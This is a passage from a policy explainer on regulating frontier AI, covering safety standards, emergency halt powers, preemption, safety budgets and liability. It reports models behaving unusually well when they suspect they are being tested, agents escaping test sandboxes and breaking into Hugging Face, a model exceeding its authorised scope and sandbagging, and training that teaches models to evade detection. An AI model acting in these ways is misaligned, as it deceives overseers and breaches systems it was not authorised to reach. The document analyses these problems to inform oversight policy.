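| Senate talks, September 2026 | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | The commerce secretary, on request |
| FRONTIER Act | Enough mitigation for benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verification organisation |
| ARI's blueprint | A framework that meets federal standards, and compliance with it | Government examiners |
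| Safety case | That this model is safe enough for this use | A reviewer named by the law |

### Whether a law can require alignment

None of these standards simply requires a developer to make its model aligned. A legislature could impose that duty, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee or verify alignment in a highly capable model. The duty would ban every frontier model if a court read it strictly, and a developer could satisfy it by making an effort if the court read it loosely.

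This doesn't settle the matter, because the law often forbids outcomes that no company can rule out. A food company is liable for selling contaminated meat even though no inspection is perfect. A more serious problem is that alignment doesn't by itself protect strangers from a malicious user, such as a wholesaler who orders the break-in out of spite. To protect the woman in hospital, a statute would have to list things that the agent mustn't do to anyone, such as entering a computer without its owner's permission.

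Drafters can get closer to this with rules about behaviour. ARI's blueprint requires every framework to cover risks including misalignment and loss of control, with thresholds based on how the model behaves or scores in tests. A standard might, for example, require an agent to stay within its authorised task in at least 99.9 per cent of test runs.

Such a rule works best when a model fails a test. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A result like that is good evidence of a problem because the model did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI made the decision itself, and California's SB 53 would have required it only if OpenAI had promised to do so in its framework.

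Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 3,000 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of finding no failures. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, it will overstep about 100 times a day. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, the developer would need to run about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure.

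The model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes remarked during alignment tests that it was probably being tested, and it tended to behave unusually well when it did. More tests of the same kind can't fix this. A developer can disguise the tests better, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised them, but neither method is reliable enough to serve as a legal guarantee.

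Anthropic's system cards have included ratings of misaligned behaviour. One AI system puts the model through many simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts, typically from 1 (best) to 10. The average score is useful for comparing models on the same tests, but a law that capped it would treat some very different models alike. A model that scored 1 in 94 of 100 conversations and 10 in the other six would average about 1.5, and so could a model that was slightly unreliable in all 100.

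Early in 2026, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". That may be an honest summary of the evidence, but no statute specifies whether the risk is low enough. A law can reasonably forbid the release of a model that fails current tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is aligned.

### Making every loss of control reportable

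Lawmakers could encourage alignment indirectly by making its failures expensive or embarrassing. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control is a reportable incident in itself, whereas the state laws cover it only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose agents kept escaping from tests would have to report each escape to the government within 72 hours. Fixing each hole in the test environment wouldn't stop the escapes for long, because there is usually another hole, so the developer would have a good reason to train a model that doesn't try to escape.

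Reports of escapes could also stop because the model had learned to escape unnoticed. When a developer trains a model on the misbehaviour it detects, it may teach the model to avoid detection. Reports could also stop because the developer was monitoring the model less closely. A developer that monitors every action its agents take will find more escapes than a careless competitor, so a regulator that punished developers for the number of escapes they reported would be punishing good monitoring.

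Auditors could reduce this problem by staging escapes and counting how many the company notices. Suppose one company catches 40 of 50 staged escapes and reports 80 real ones. If it catches real and staged escapes at the same rate, the true number is about 100. A competitor that catches 5 of 50 and reports 5 real ones has probably had about 50. The first company would then have had about twice as many escapes as its competitor, although it reported 16 times as many. Real escapes may be harder to detect than staged ones, in which case both estimates would be too low.

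Aviation regulators protect many pilots from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. ARI would apply a related rule to the disclosures it wants about automated AI research, under which the government couldn't penalise a developer solely for making a truthful disclosure.

Employees are the people most likely to know that a company has stopped looking for safety problems. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill, as introduced, gives them no way to report violations. The bill also gives officials no power to subpoena a developer's records after an incident, so an investigation would depend heavily on what the developer chose to hand over.

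### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

For more urgent dangers, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. The power covers development and internal use as well as release, and it would work like this:

1. The Secretary learns of an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of the scale the bill defines (at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage). The warning may come from a verification organisation.
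2. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary may issue a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
3. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that the risk exists. This order expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it when the developer meets those conditions or the risk passes.
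5. The developer may demand an expedited administrative hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order.
6. The developer may then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in July, so $10 million would be less than 6 per cent of its revenue for one day. The threat of prosecution would probably concern executives more.

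Only very large developers have to retain a verifier, so only they have someone with a duty to alert the Secretary. A smaller company could train an equally dangerous model, and the Secretary might learn of it only from an incident report. The Secretary is also not required to act on a warning.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained, would require a court order before the government could suspend a model. Business Today reports that the bill's threshold for intervention is similar: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or severely injured, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would likewise have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would have to seek the order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt the model independently.

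ARI would let senior officials issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it.

| Proposal | Who orders the first halt | When a court becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 days | After the order, if the developer challenges it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Before any suspension |
| ARI's blueprint | Designated senior officials, for 72 hours | Within 72 hours, if officials want an extension |

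### Speed, error and political abuse

The argument for letting an official stop a model before going to a judge is speed. A model attacking power stations could do enormous damage while government lawyers prepare their papers, and the judge may need time to understand the evidence. But American judges can issue emergency orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so requiring a judge's approval needn't mean waiting for weeks. Officials would need persuasive evidence at the start, though, which is hardest to have when a danger is new.

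Failing to stop a dangerous model could lead to deaths, which no later court ruling can undo, but a mistaken order could also do harm. A provisional order stopping all of a developer's models for 45 days would cost a company earning $65 billion a year about $8 billion in revenue, eight times the bill's minimum for catastrophic property damage. Lost revenue isn't the same as harm to society, but the order would also cut off hospitals, businesses and people defending computer systems. A narrower order, such as one disabling the model's hacking abilities, would usually be better, and the FRONTIER Act allows restrictions short of suspension.

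The strongest reason to involve a judge is the risk of political abuse. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, who could use an order to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help its competitor. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing, but a provisional order might expire before a court ruled on it, and by then the company could have lost a major product launch. Anthropic has an interest in the stricter procedure because an order might apply to its own models, but anyone who distrusts the administration in power would also have reason to want it.

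ARI's version seems the best of the three because it lets officials act immediately but requires them to defend the order to a judge within three days if they want to keep it in force. Its weakness is that the order stays in force while the court considers the request, and ARI doesn't specify how long that can last.

### How officials restricted models in June 2026

The nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models involved none of these procedures. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which in effect ordered it to withdraw the model from the public, according to Bullock.

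Bullock takes no firm position on whether the decision was right, because that depends on how serious a vulnerability in the model was. He objects to the method, because the government appeared to have been caught by surprise and used powers that Congress hadn't written with AI in mind, and Anthropic got no due process. ARI claims more broadly that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though its blueprint doesn't list the cases. The June executive order on testing doesn't fill this gap, since it is voluntary.

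The choice is therefore between a power with written limits and whatever power officials can find in older statutes. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers as well as the public. The act wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June shutdown, because its nineteen days would have fit within a 45-day provisional order. But it would have forced officials to explain the danger and say how Anthropic could get the order lifted. An administration that wanted to avoid the procedure could also claim a different reason for acting, such as keeping technology away from foreign nationals.

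### What the House of Commons committee wants

The British proposal would allow intervention much earlier. In its November 2026 report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that may all be necessary. Read literally, the duty would require developers to succeed in preventing harm, which none could do completely. A bill would presumably have to limit the duty to certain harms or to taking reasonable steps.

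Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a separate regulator would enforce the requirements and could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend services whose risks a developer can't control. Developers had assured MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had complied.

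The regulator could use these powers while a danger was still developing, before a catastrophe was imminent. The power over testing also addresses a real risk, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The committee says companies should have a right of challenge but leaves the procedure to the eventual bill. The regulator couldn't easily control training abroad, but it could stop foreign developers from serving British customers.

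The government hasn't adopted the whole plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and proposed an international "Manchester compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027. His four guardrails are human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. They don't include a regulator that can halt a model. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether.

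### The FRONTIER Act and state law

In the United States, the debate over safety standards also involves preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The discussion draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that business groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticised its preemption clause. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the tech industry would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

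The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, narrowed this to new state duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It dropped the three-year limit. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The clause targeted the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

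In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Democrats won the election, Trahan published an outline of her rewrite on 19 November. Her rewrite would turn the clause into "floor preemption", which overrides only weaker state laws. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte.

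A federal floor is simple to apply only when the state and federal requirements differ in one respect. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents is weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably replace it. An audit that the public can read is harder to compare with a more thorough one that stays confidential. The bill would also need to say whether courts should compare whole statutes or individual clauses. Broadband Breakfast raises the more basic question of who decides which law is more protective.

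The technology industry's best argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is that a developer generally trains one model for the whole country. If each state sets its own rules, the strictest state in effect regulates everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. A federal floor would leave much of this problem in place, because states could still set stricter rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but very few of those bills concerned frontier developers. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

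Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so removing state protections would mean relying on the promise of a federal law. In February 2026 the White House helped stop a Republican frontier bill in Utah, calling the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The states also supplied most of the wording that federal drafters now use.

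Bullock would accept a trade in which federal rules replace only the equivalent state rules. He thinks that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to supervise AI companies properly, and that it should start building this capacity before it needs it. ARI would let companies satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal duty that covers the same conduct and is at least as strict. This would spare companies duplicate work and leave stricter state rules in force.

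Many Republicans wanted a federal bill mainly for a uniform national standard, and Trahan's floor removes much of that uniformity. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even with the Democrats' new majority, her version could need votes from as many as four Republican senators.

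## Who pays for the safety work

Every standard described so far costs money to meet. A legislature can fix how much a developer must spend, or it can set the standard and let the developer work out the cost. It has four main ways to make a developer commit resources:

- require it to spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety;
- reserve a share of its compute for safety work;
- charge a fee or levy that pays for a regulator, outside testers or independent research;
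- impose a duty of result, such as passing a test before release, and leave the budget to the company.

None of the laws and bills described so far requires developers to devote a set share of their spending or compute to safety. New York charges large developers for the office that supervises them, and the EU requires providers to reduce systemic risks, whatever that costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that also mostly don't address how much developers spend on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, and that regulators could block a model whose risks were unacceptable. None of the five principles she lists is a minimum safety budget.

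### The one-third proposal

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They asked big technology firms and government funders to spend "at least one-third" of what they put into AI research on safety and ethical use. The group of 25 included some of the most cited researchers in the field. Their proposal was an appeal rather than a draft law, and they didn't say how anyone would enforce it.

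They argued that safety research was far behind. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and they didn't expect the remaining problems to go away as models improved. But they didn't derive the figure of one third from an estimate of how much research those problems need. They described it as comparable to the companies' funding for capabilities, which is a loose comparison, since capabilities would still get twice as much if they received the rest.

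Their broad list of eligible research includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), honesty, robustness in new situations, reducing bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. It doesn't include protecting the developer's own computers against hackers, which they call for elsewhere as a governance measure.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

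OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent and the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

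It's hard to say exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted.

Even a fully kept pledge would soon have amounted to a small share of the company's compute. If a company starts with 100 units of compute, triples that total every year and gives its safety team 5 units a year, the team's share falls from 5 per cent in the first year to less than 0.2 per cent (5 of 2,700 units) in the fourth. A statute that copied the pledge would need to specify which total the percentage applies to, when the company must provide the compute, and whether an hour on an old chip counts as much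 as an hour on a new one.

### What developers commit now

Outsiders still know little about how much developers spend on safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running models), but it has no separate category for safety.

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources in early 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but wouldn't give their own figures. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which may well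 be true but is almost impossible for outsiders to check.

Anthropic has since reported that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This may understate the share, because when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. A one-third rule applied to compute would still require more than five times as much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that outside evaluators could monitor.

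OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure shouldn't be compared with the Superalignment pledge, because it covers the ongoing monitoring of today's agents, while the pledge was meant to support research on future models.

Safety work also delays companies' model development. When OpenAI paused training in the summer, it also shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delays may cost more than the extra staff,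 but a safety budget wouldn't include that cost.

### What $10 billion owes under a one-third rule

A one-third rule would require a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research to spend about $3.3 billion of it on safety. To keep all $10 billion for other research, the developer would have to add $5 billion for safety, which would be a third of the new $15 billion total.

Whether it already complies depends on what counts. The amounts below are invented, and all of them are part of the $10 billion.

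| Work | Cost | Running total if it counts as safety | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Security for weights and networks | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Content moderation | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Reinforcement learning that makes the model follow instructions more reliably | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion | Nothing |

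The developer could owe $2.7 billion or nothing for the same work, depending on how that work is classified. The last row makes the most difference and is the hardest to classify. Training a model to do only what its user asked might have stopped the agent in the earlier example from guessing the supplier's password, but it also makes the agent a better product, and the company would have paid for it without any rule.

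A legislature could count half of such work, which would leave the developer $0.8 billion short, or exclude it, as Anthropic did in its own figures. Excluding it is the safer choice for a mandatory share, because the purpose is to fund work that the market doesn't. But it would give companies a reason to prefer safety research with no commercial use, even when a commercially useful method would protect more people.

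Monitoring raises a similar problem. A 20 per cent overhead on $10 billion of compute would add $2 billion, or about 17 per cent of the new total. That would take the developer halfway to a one-third share before it paid for any research.

### Whether anyone could check

A spending rule is attractive mainly because an accountant can verify spending in a way that nobody can verify a model's safety. An accountant can confirm that a company paid 400 researchers and rented 50,000 chips, but can't easily tell what the researchers were trying to achieve. Casper and colleagues' itemised accounts, with a reason for each exemption, would also help here, though auditors would need enough technical knowledge to reject a bad reason.

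Compute leaves better records than salaries do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload with its chip hours, chip type, user, model and data, and then publish the totals. Logging the chip type would expose a company that gave its safety team only old hardware.

Dean and Larsen separate capabilities research from everything else, so an auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of compute without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand companies trying to cheat, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size might be small enough to verify a fall from 66 per cent to 20, but it could hide much of a safety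 share as small as Anthropic's.

Spending rules also reward waste. If one company finds a $10 million method that works better than another's $1 billion programme, only the second company gets much credit under the rule. Under a duty of result, a company that meets the standard cheaply keeps the savings. But it will tend to spend just enough to pass, and passing today's tests is weak evidence of safety. Requiring developers to spend a set share on safety would keep some money going into work on risks that nobody has a test for yet.

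### Fees and levies

Much safety research is also a public good. If one developer pays for a better way to detect deception in models and publishes it, its competitors can use the method for free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the work, even if all of them must meet the same safety standard. A levy addresses this by collecting money from every developer to fund research that all of them can use.

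Relabelling is less of a problem with a levy, because the money leaves the company. Even a 1 per cent levy on the example developer's research spending would raise $100 million, about ten times the annual budget of the American centre for AI standards. Other industries already pay for their supervision. American nuclear operators, for example, cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees. Paying a public body also avoids some of the conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires and pays its own auditor, though an agency that depends on fees may become reluctant to stop the companies that pay them.

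Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used for AI, to pay for safety research. Chips are easier to count than research projects, but a general chip tax would also fall on hospitals and universities that don't train dangerous models.

Outsiders may not be able to do the work they are paid for, because some alignment research requires the weights of an unreleased model and thousands of chips. A levy to fund them would have to come with a right of access, or most of the useful research would stay inside the companies.

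### Customers or capability research

A company that moves compute into safety has to take it from other uses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Few other current proposals require a minimum share. Gan built an economic model of who should give up the compute.

His baseline developer puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 45 per cent into serving customers and 5 per cent into safety. If it had to raise safety to 15 per cent, it could take the extra ten percentage points from serving customers, which would cut their compute by 22 per cent but keep new models on schedule. Taking them from capability research instead would cut research compute by a fifth. In the model, the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, so progress would slow by about 11 per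 cent.

Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available to them once capability research is finished. If customers could use most of those chips immediately, the delay does more harm than taking compute from customers now, so the compute for safety work should come from customers. In the baseline, capability research should give up compute too if customers' share of compute after that point is below 63.5 per cent. Gan adds that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, in the model it is better to take compute from capability research, whatever share customers get later.

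In Gan's model, extra safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower, with a limited loss of service to customers. These percentages depend on assumed risks and an assumed return on safety research, so they aren't forecasts. The finding that early spending does more good, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, is more useful to legislators. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share for safety sacrifices little, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities.

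### The cost of paying alone

Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. OpenAI slowed its training in August while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Gan's square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind by putting more compute into safety. Suppose two developers have equal compute for research, and one must put a third of it into safety while the other puts in 6 per cent. The first has 29 per cent less compute for capabilities and progresses about 16 per cent more slowly, so after a year it is nearly two months behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that was alone in putting a third of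 its research compute into safety could lose most of its lead within a year or two.

If the rule covers both developers, neither falls behind the other. Managers can also tell shareholders that the safety work is mandatory, which matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. Developers abroad would still gain ground. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If an American rule delayed developers by two months a year, it would use up a six-month lead in about three years. That estimate is crude because it ignores how better models speed up research, but it suggests that the United States could keep its lead under a national rule for a while, and that an international rule would eventually be necessary.

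### Turning compute into safety work

Extra money doesn't help much if there is nobody to hire. Glass.ai's count, even if it is far too low, suggests that experienced safety researchers are scarce. Automated alignment research could ease the shortage by having AI agents propose experiments, write and run the code, and analyse the results. A developer could then expand its safety work by assigning more chips to it, which was the long-term plan for the Superalignment team.

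AI already carries out some safety research. In Anthropic's July sample, safety took 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI, twice its share of research compute overall. But the same agents also speed up capability research. METR reviewed Anthropic and found that it was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Because METR was examining capability research, this is only indirect evidence about alignment, where results are usually harder to score.

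Checking the results is likely to be the bottleneck. If people have to do a fifth of the work on a project themselves, even infinitely fast agents can make it only five times faster. People can't safely skip the checks, because a misaligned agent might produce alignment research that looks sound but isn't. Monitoring may not catch this, as Astra showed when it sandbagged on instruction.

Automation would also make a compute share easier to evade. A company can give 10,000 agents a new task in minutes, much faster than it could retrain 100 interpretability specialists as pretraining engineers. An inspector who checked the allocation once a quarter could see a large safety programme without knowing it was only a week old, so a rule based on compute would need continuous logs.

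## Liability when a model causes harm

Liability determines who pays after a model injures someone. It also gives the developer, who may have to compensate the victims, a financial reason to prevent injuries. The strength of that incentive depends on what victims must prove and how much the company can lose.

### One injury under three forms of liability

The woman in the earlier example missed her heart medicine because an agent guessed a password and restarted a server. To win a negligence claim against the model's developer, she would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. If the developer had seen the model break into locked servers during testing and released it anyway, she would have a good case, provided she could get the test results. Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law gives weight even to voluntary safety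 standards, so a developer's failure to follow its own published framework could also help her case.

If a developer had tested a model as carefully as anyone could and found nothing wrong, a person injured by the model would lose a negligence suit, although her injury would be the same as if the developer had been careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties.

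Product liability concerns what a company sold rather than how it behaved. American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item departs from the design, from design defects, which every copy shares, and from inadequate warnings. The woman would probably allege a design defect, because the developer could have trained the model to stop at a locked server. In many states she would have to show that this safer design was feasible. The developer might reply that no known training method reliably removes the behaviour, or that the second company, which built the agent, should have restricted the machines it could reach. Lawyers often call product liability strict because the plaintiff needn't prove carelessness, but in design cases a jury usually weighs the benefit of a precaution against its cost, much as it would for negligence.

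A stricter rule applies to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would apply the rule to frontier AI development too. The woman would then have to prove only that the model caused her injury. But courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities, so a judge might not apply it to a widely used office assistant.

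| Form of liability | What she must prove besides the injury and its cause | Result if the developer took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless | She loses |
| Product liability | The model was defective | She probably loses, unless a safer design was feasible |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Nothing | She wins |

### When the possible harm exceeds the company's assets

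In symbols, Learned Hand's formula for reasonable care requires a precaution if

B < P × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss, and *P* is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. Suppose a $2 billion safety programme would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. Because that $5 billion reduction exceeds the programme's cost, the developer has a duty to carry it out.

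Now suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets. A court could order it to pay $1 trillion, but it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of that. Under strict liability, the programme therefore reduces the developer's own expected loss only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. Because the programme costs $2 billion, a developer that cares only about money would not fund it.

A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Weil's article in Noema applies it to an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, a worse disaster costs it nothing more.

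Strict liability gives this company less reason to act than negligence does. Under a negligence rule, a company that runs the programme isn't careless, so it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The programme then saves it the whole $1 billion. That is still less than the programme costs, but the company would need only $200 billion in assets for the programme to pay for itself, compared with $400 billion under strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage if no court could discover afterwards that the company had skipped the programme.

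### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's main remedy, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make companies that cause smaller accidents, which they can pay for, also pay for the risk of disasters that could not be compensated. Weil calls this "pulling forward" the expected liability. Courts would do it by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for the damages a company expects to pay to about equal the harm it expects to cause.

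To see how this could work, suppose the fault that might cause the $1 trillion disaster also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a separate accident that does $1 billion in damage. The safety programme would halve that chance too. A court could calculate the award as follows:

1. The company could pay $100 billion of the disaster's cost, which leaves $900 billion that it could never pay.
2. A 1 per cent chance of that unpaid loss is worth $9 billion.
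3. The smaller accident happens only one time in five, so the court must award $45 billion in punitive damages to collect $9 billion on average.

The company now expects to pay $10.2 billion without the programme and $5.1 billion with it, so it will spend the $2 billion. Its saving equals the total harm that the programme prevents, so it also has the right incentive when deciding on cheaper or more expensive precautions.

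This depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the accident had a 2 per cent chance instead of 20, the award would have to be $450 billion, which would bankrupt the company. In an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that liability works less well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

Weil would also limit punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller accident would reduce the risk of the disaster too. Otherwise, a developer facing a possible $45 billion award might block its agents from hospital and bank servers, which would prevent the smaller accidents without fixing the underlying fault. Weil concedes that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate the accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

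A court would also need a figure for the chance of disaster, and nobody has a reliable one. If the company's expert put the chance at 0.001 per cent and the victim's expert put it at 10 per cent, the award in this example could range from $45 million to $450 billion.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the award here is 45 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened, which would help Weil's argument. But a legislature couldn't remove the constitutional limit by statute.

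### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can correct the incentive before anybody suffers harm. If the law required the developer to carry $1 trillion in cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 billion for the risk without the safety programme and $5 billion with it. The developer would run the programme to get the lower premium. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes insurance requirements that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

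No insurer could sell that policy. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide were roughly $140 billion in 2024, about a seventh of the cover in the example. An insurer that promised more than it could pay would also be judgment-proof.

The insurer also has to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Car insurers can do this because they see millions of accidents, but AI has produced no catastrophes to study. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, points out that insurers are used to technologies that spread slowly while evidence about their safety accumulates. Frontier models, however, change every few months. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If no insurer will sell the cover, requiring developers to buy it would amount to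 banning development.

The usual precedent is nuclear power. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly, but it does not limit the damage a reactor can do. Reactor owners also share the cost of a major accident once the operator's insurance runs out, which gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety.

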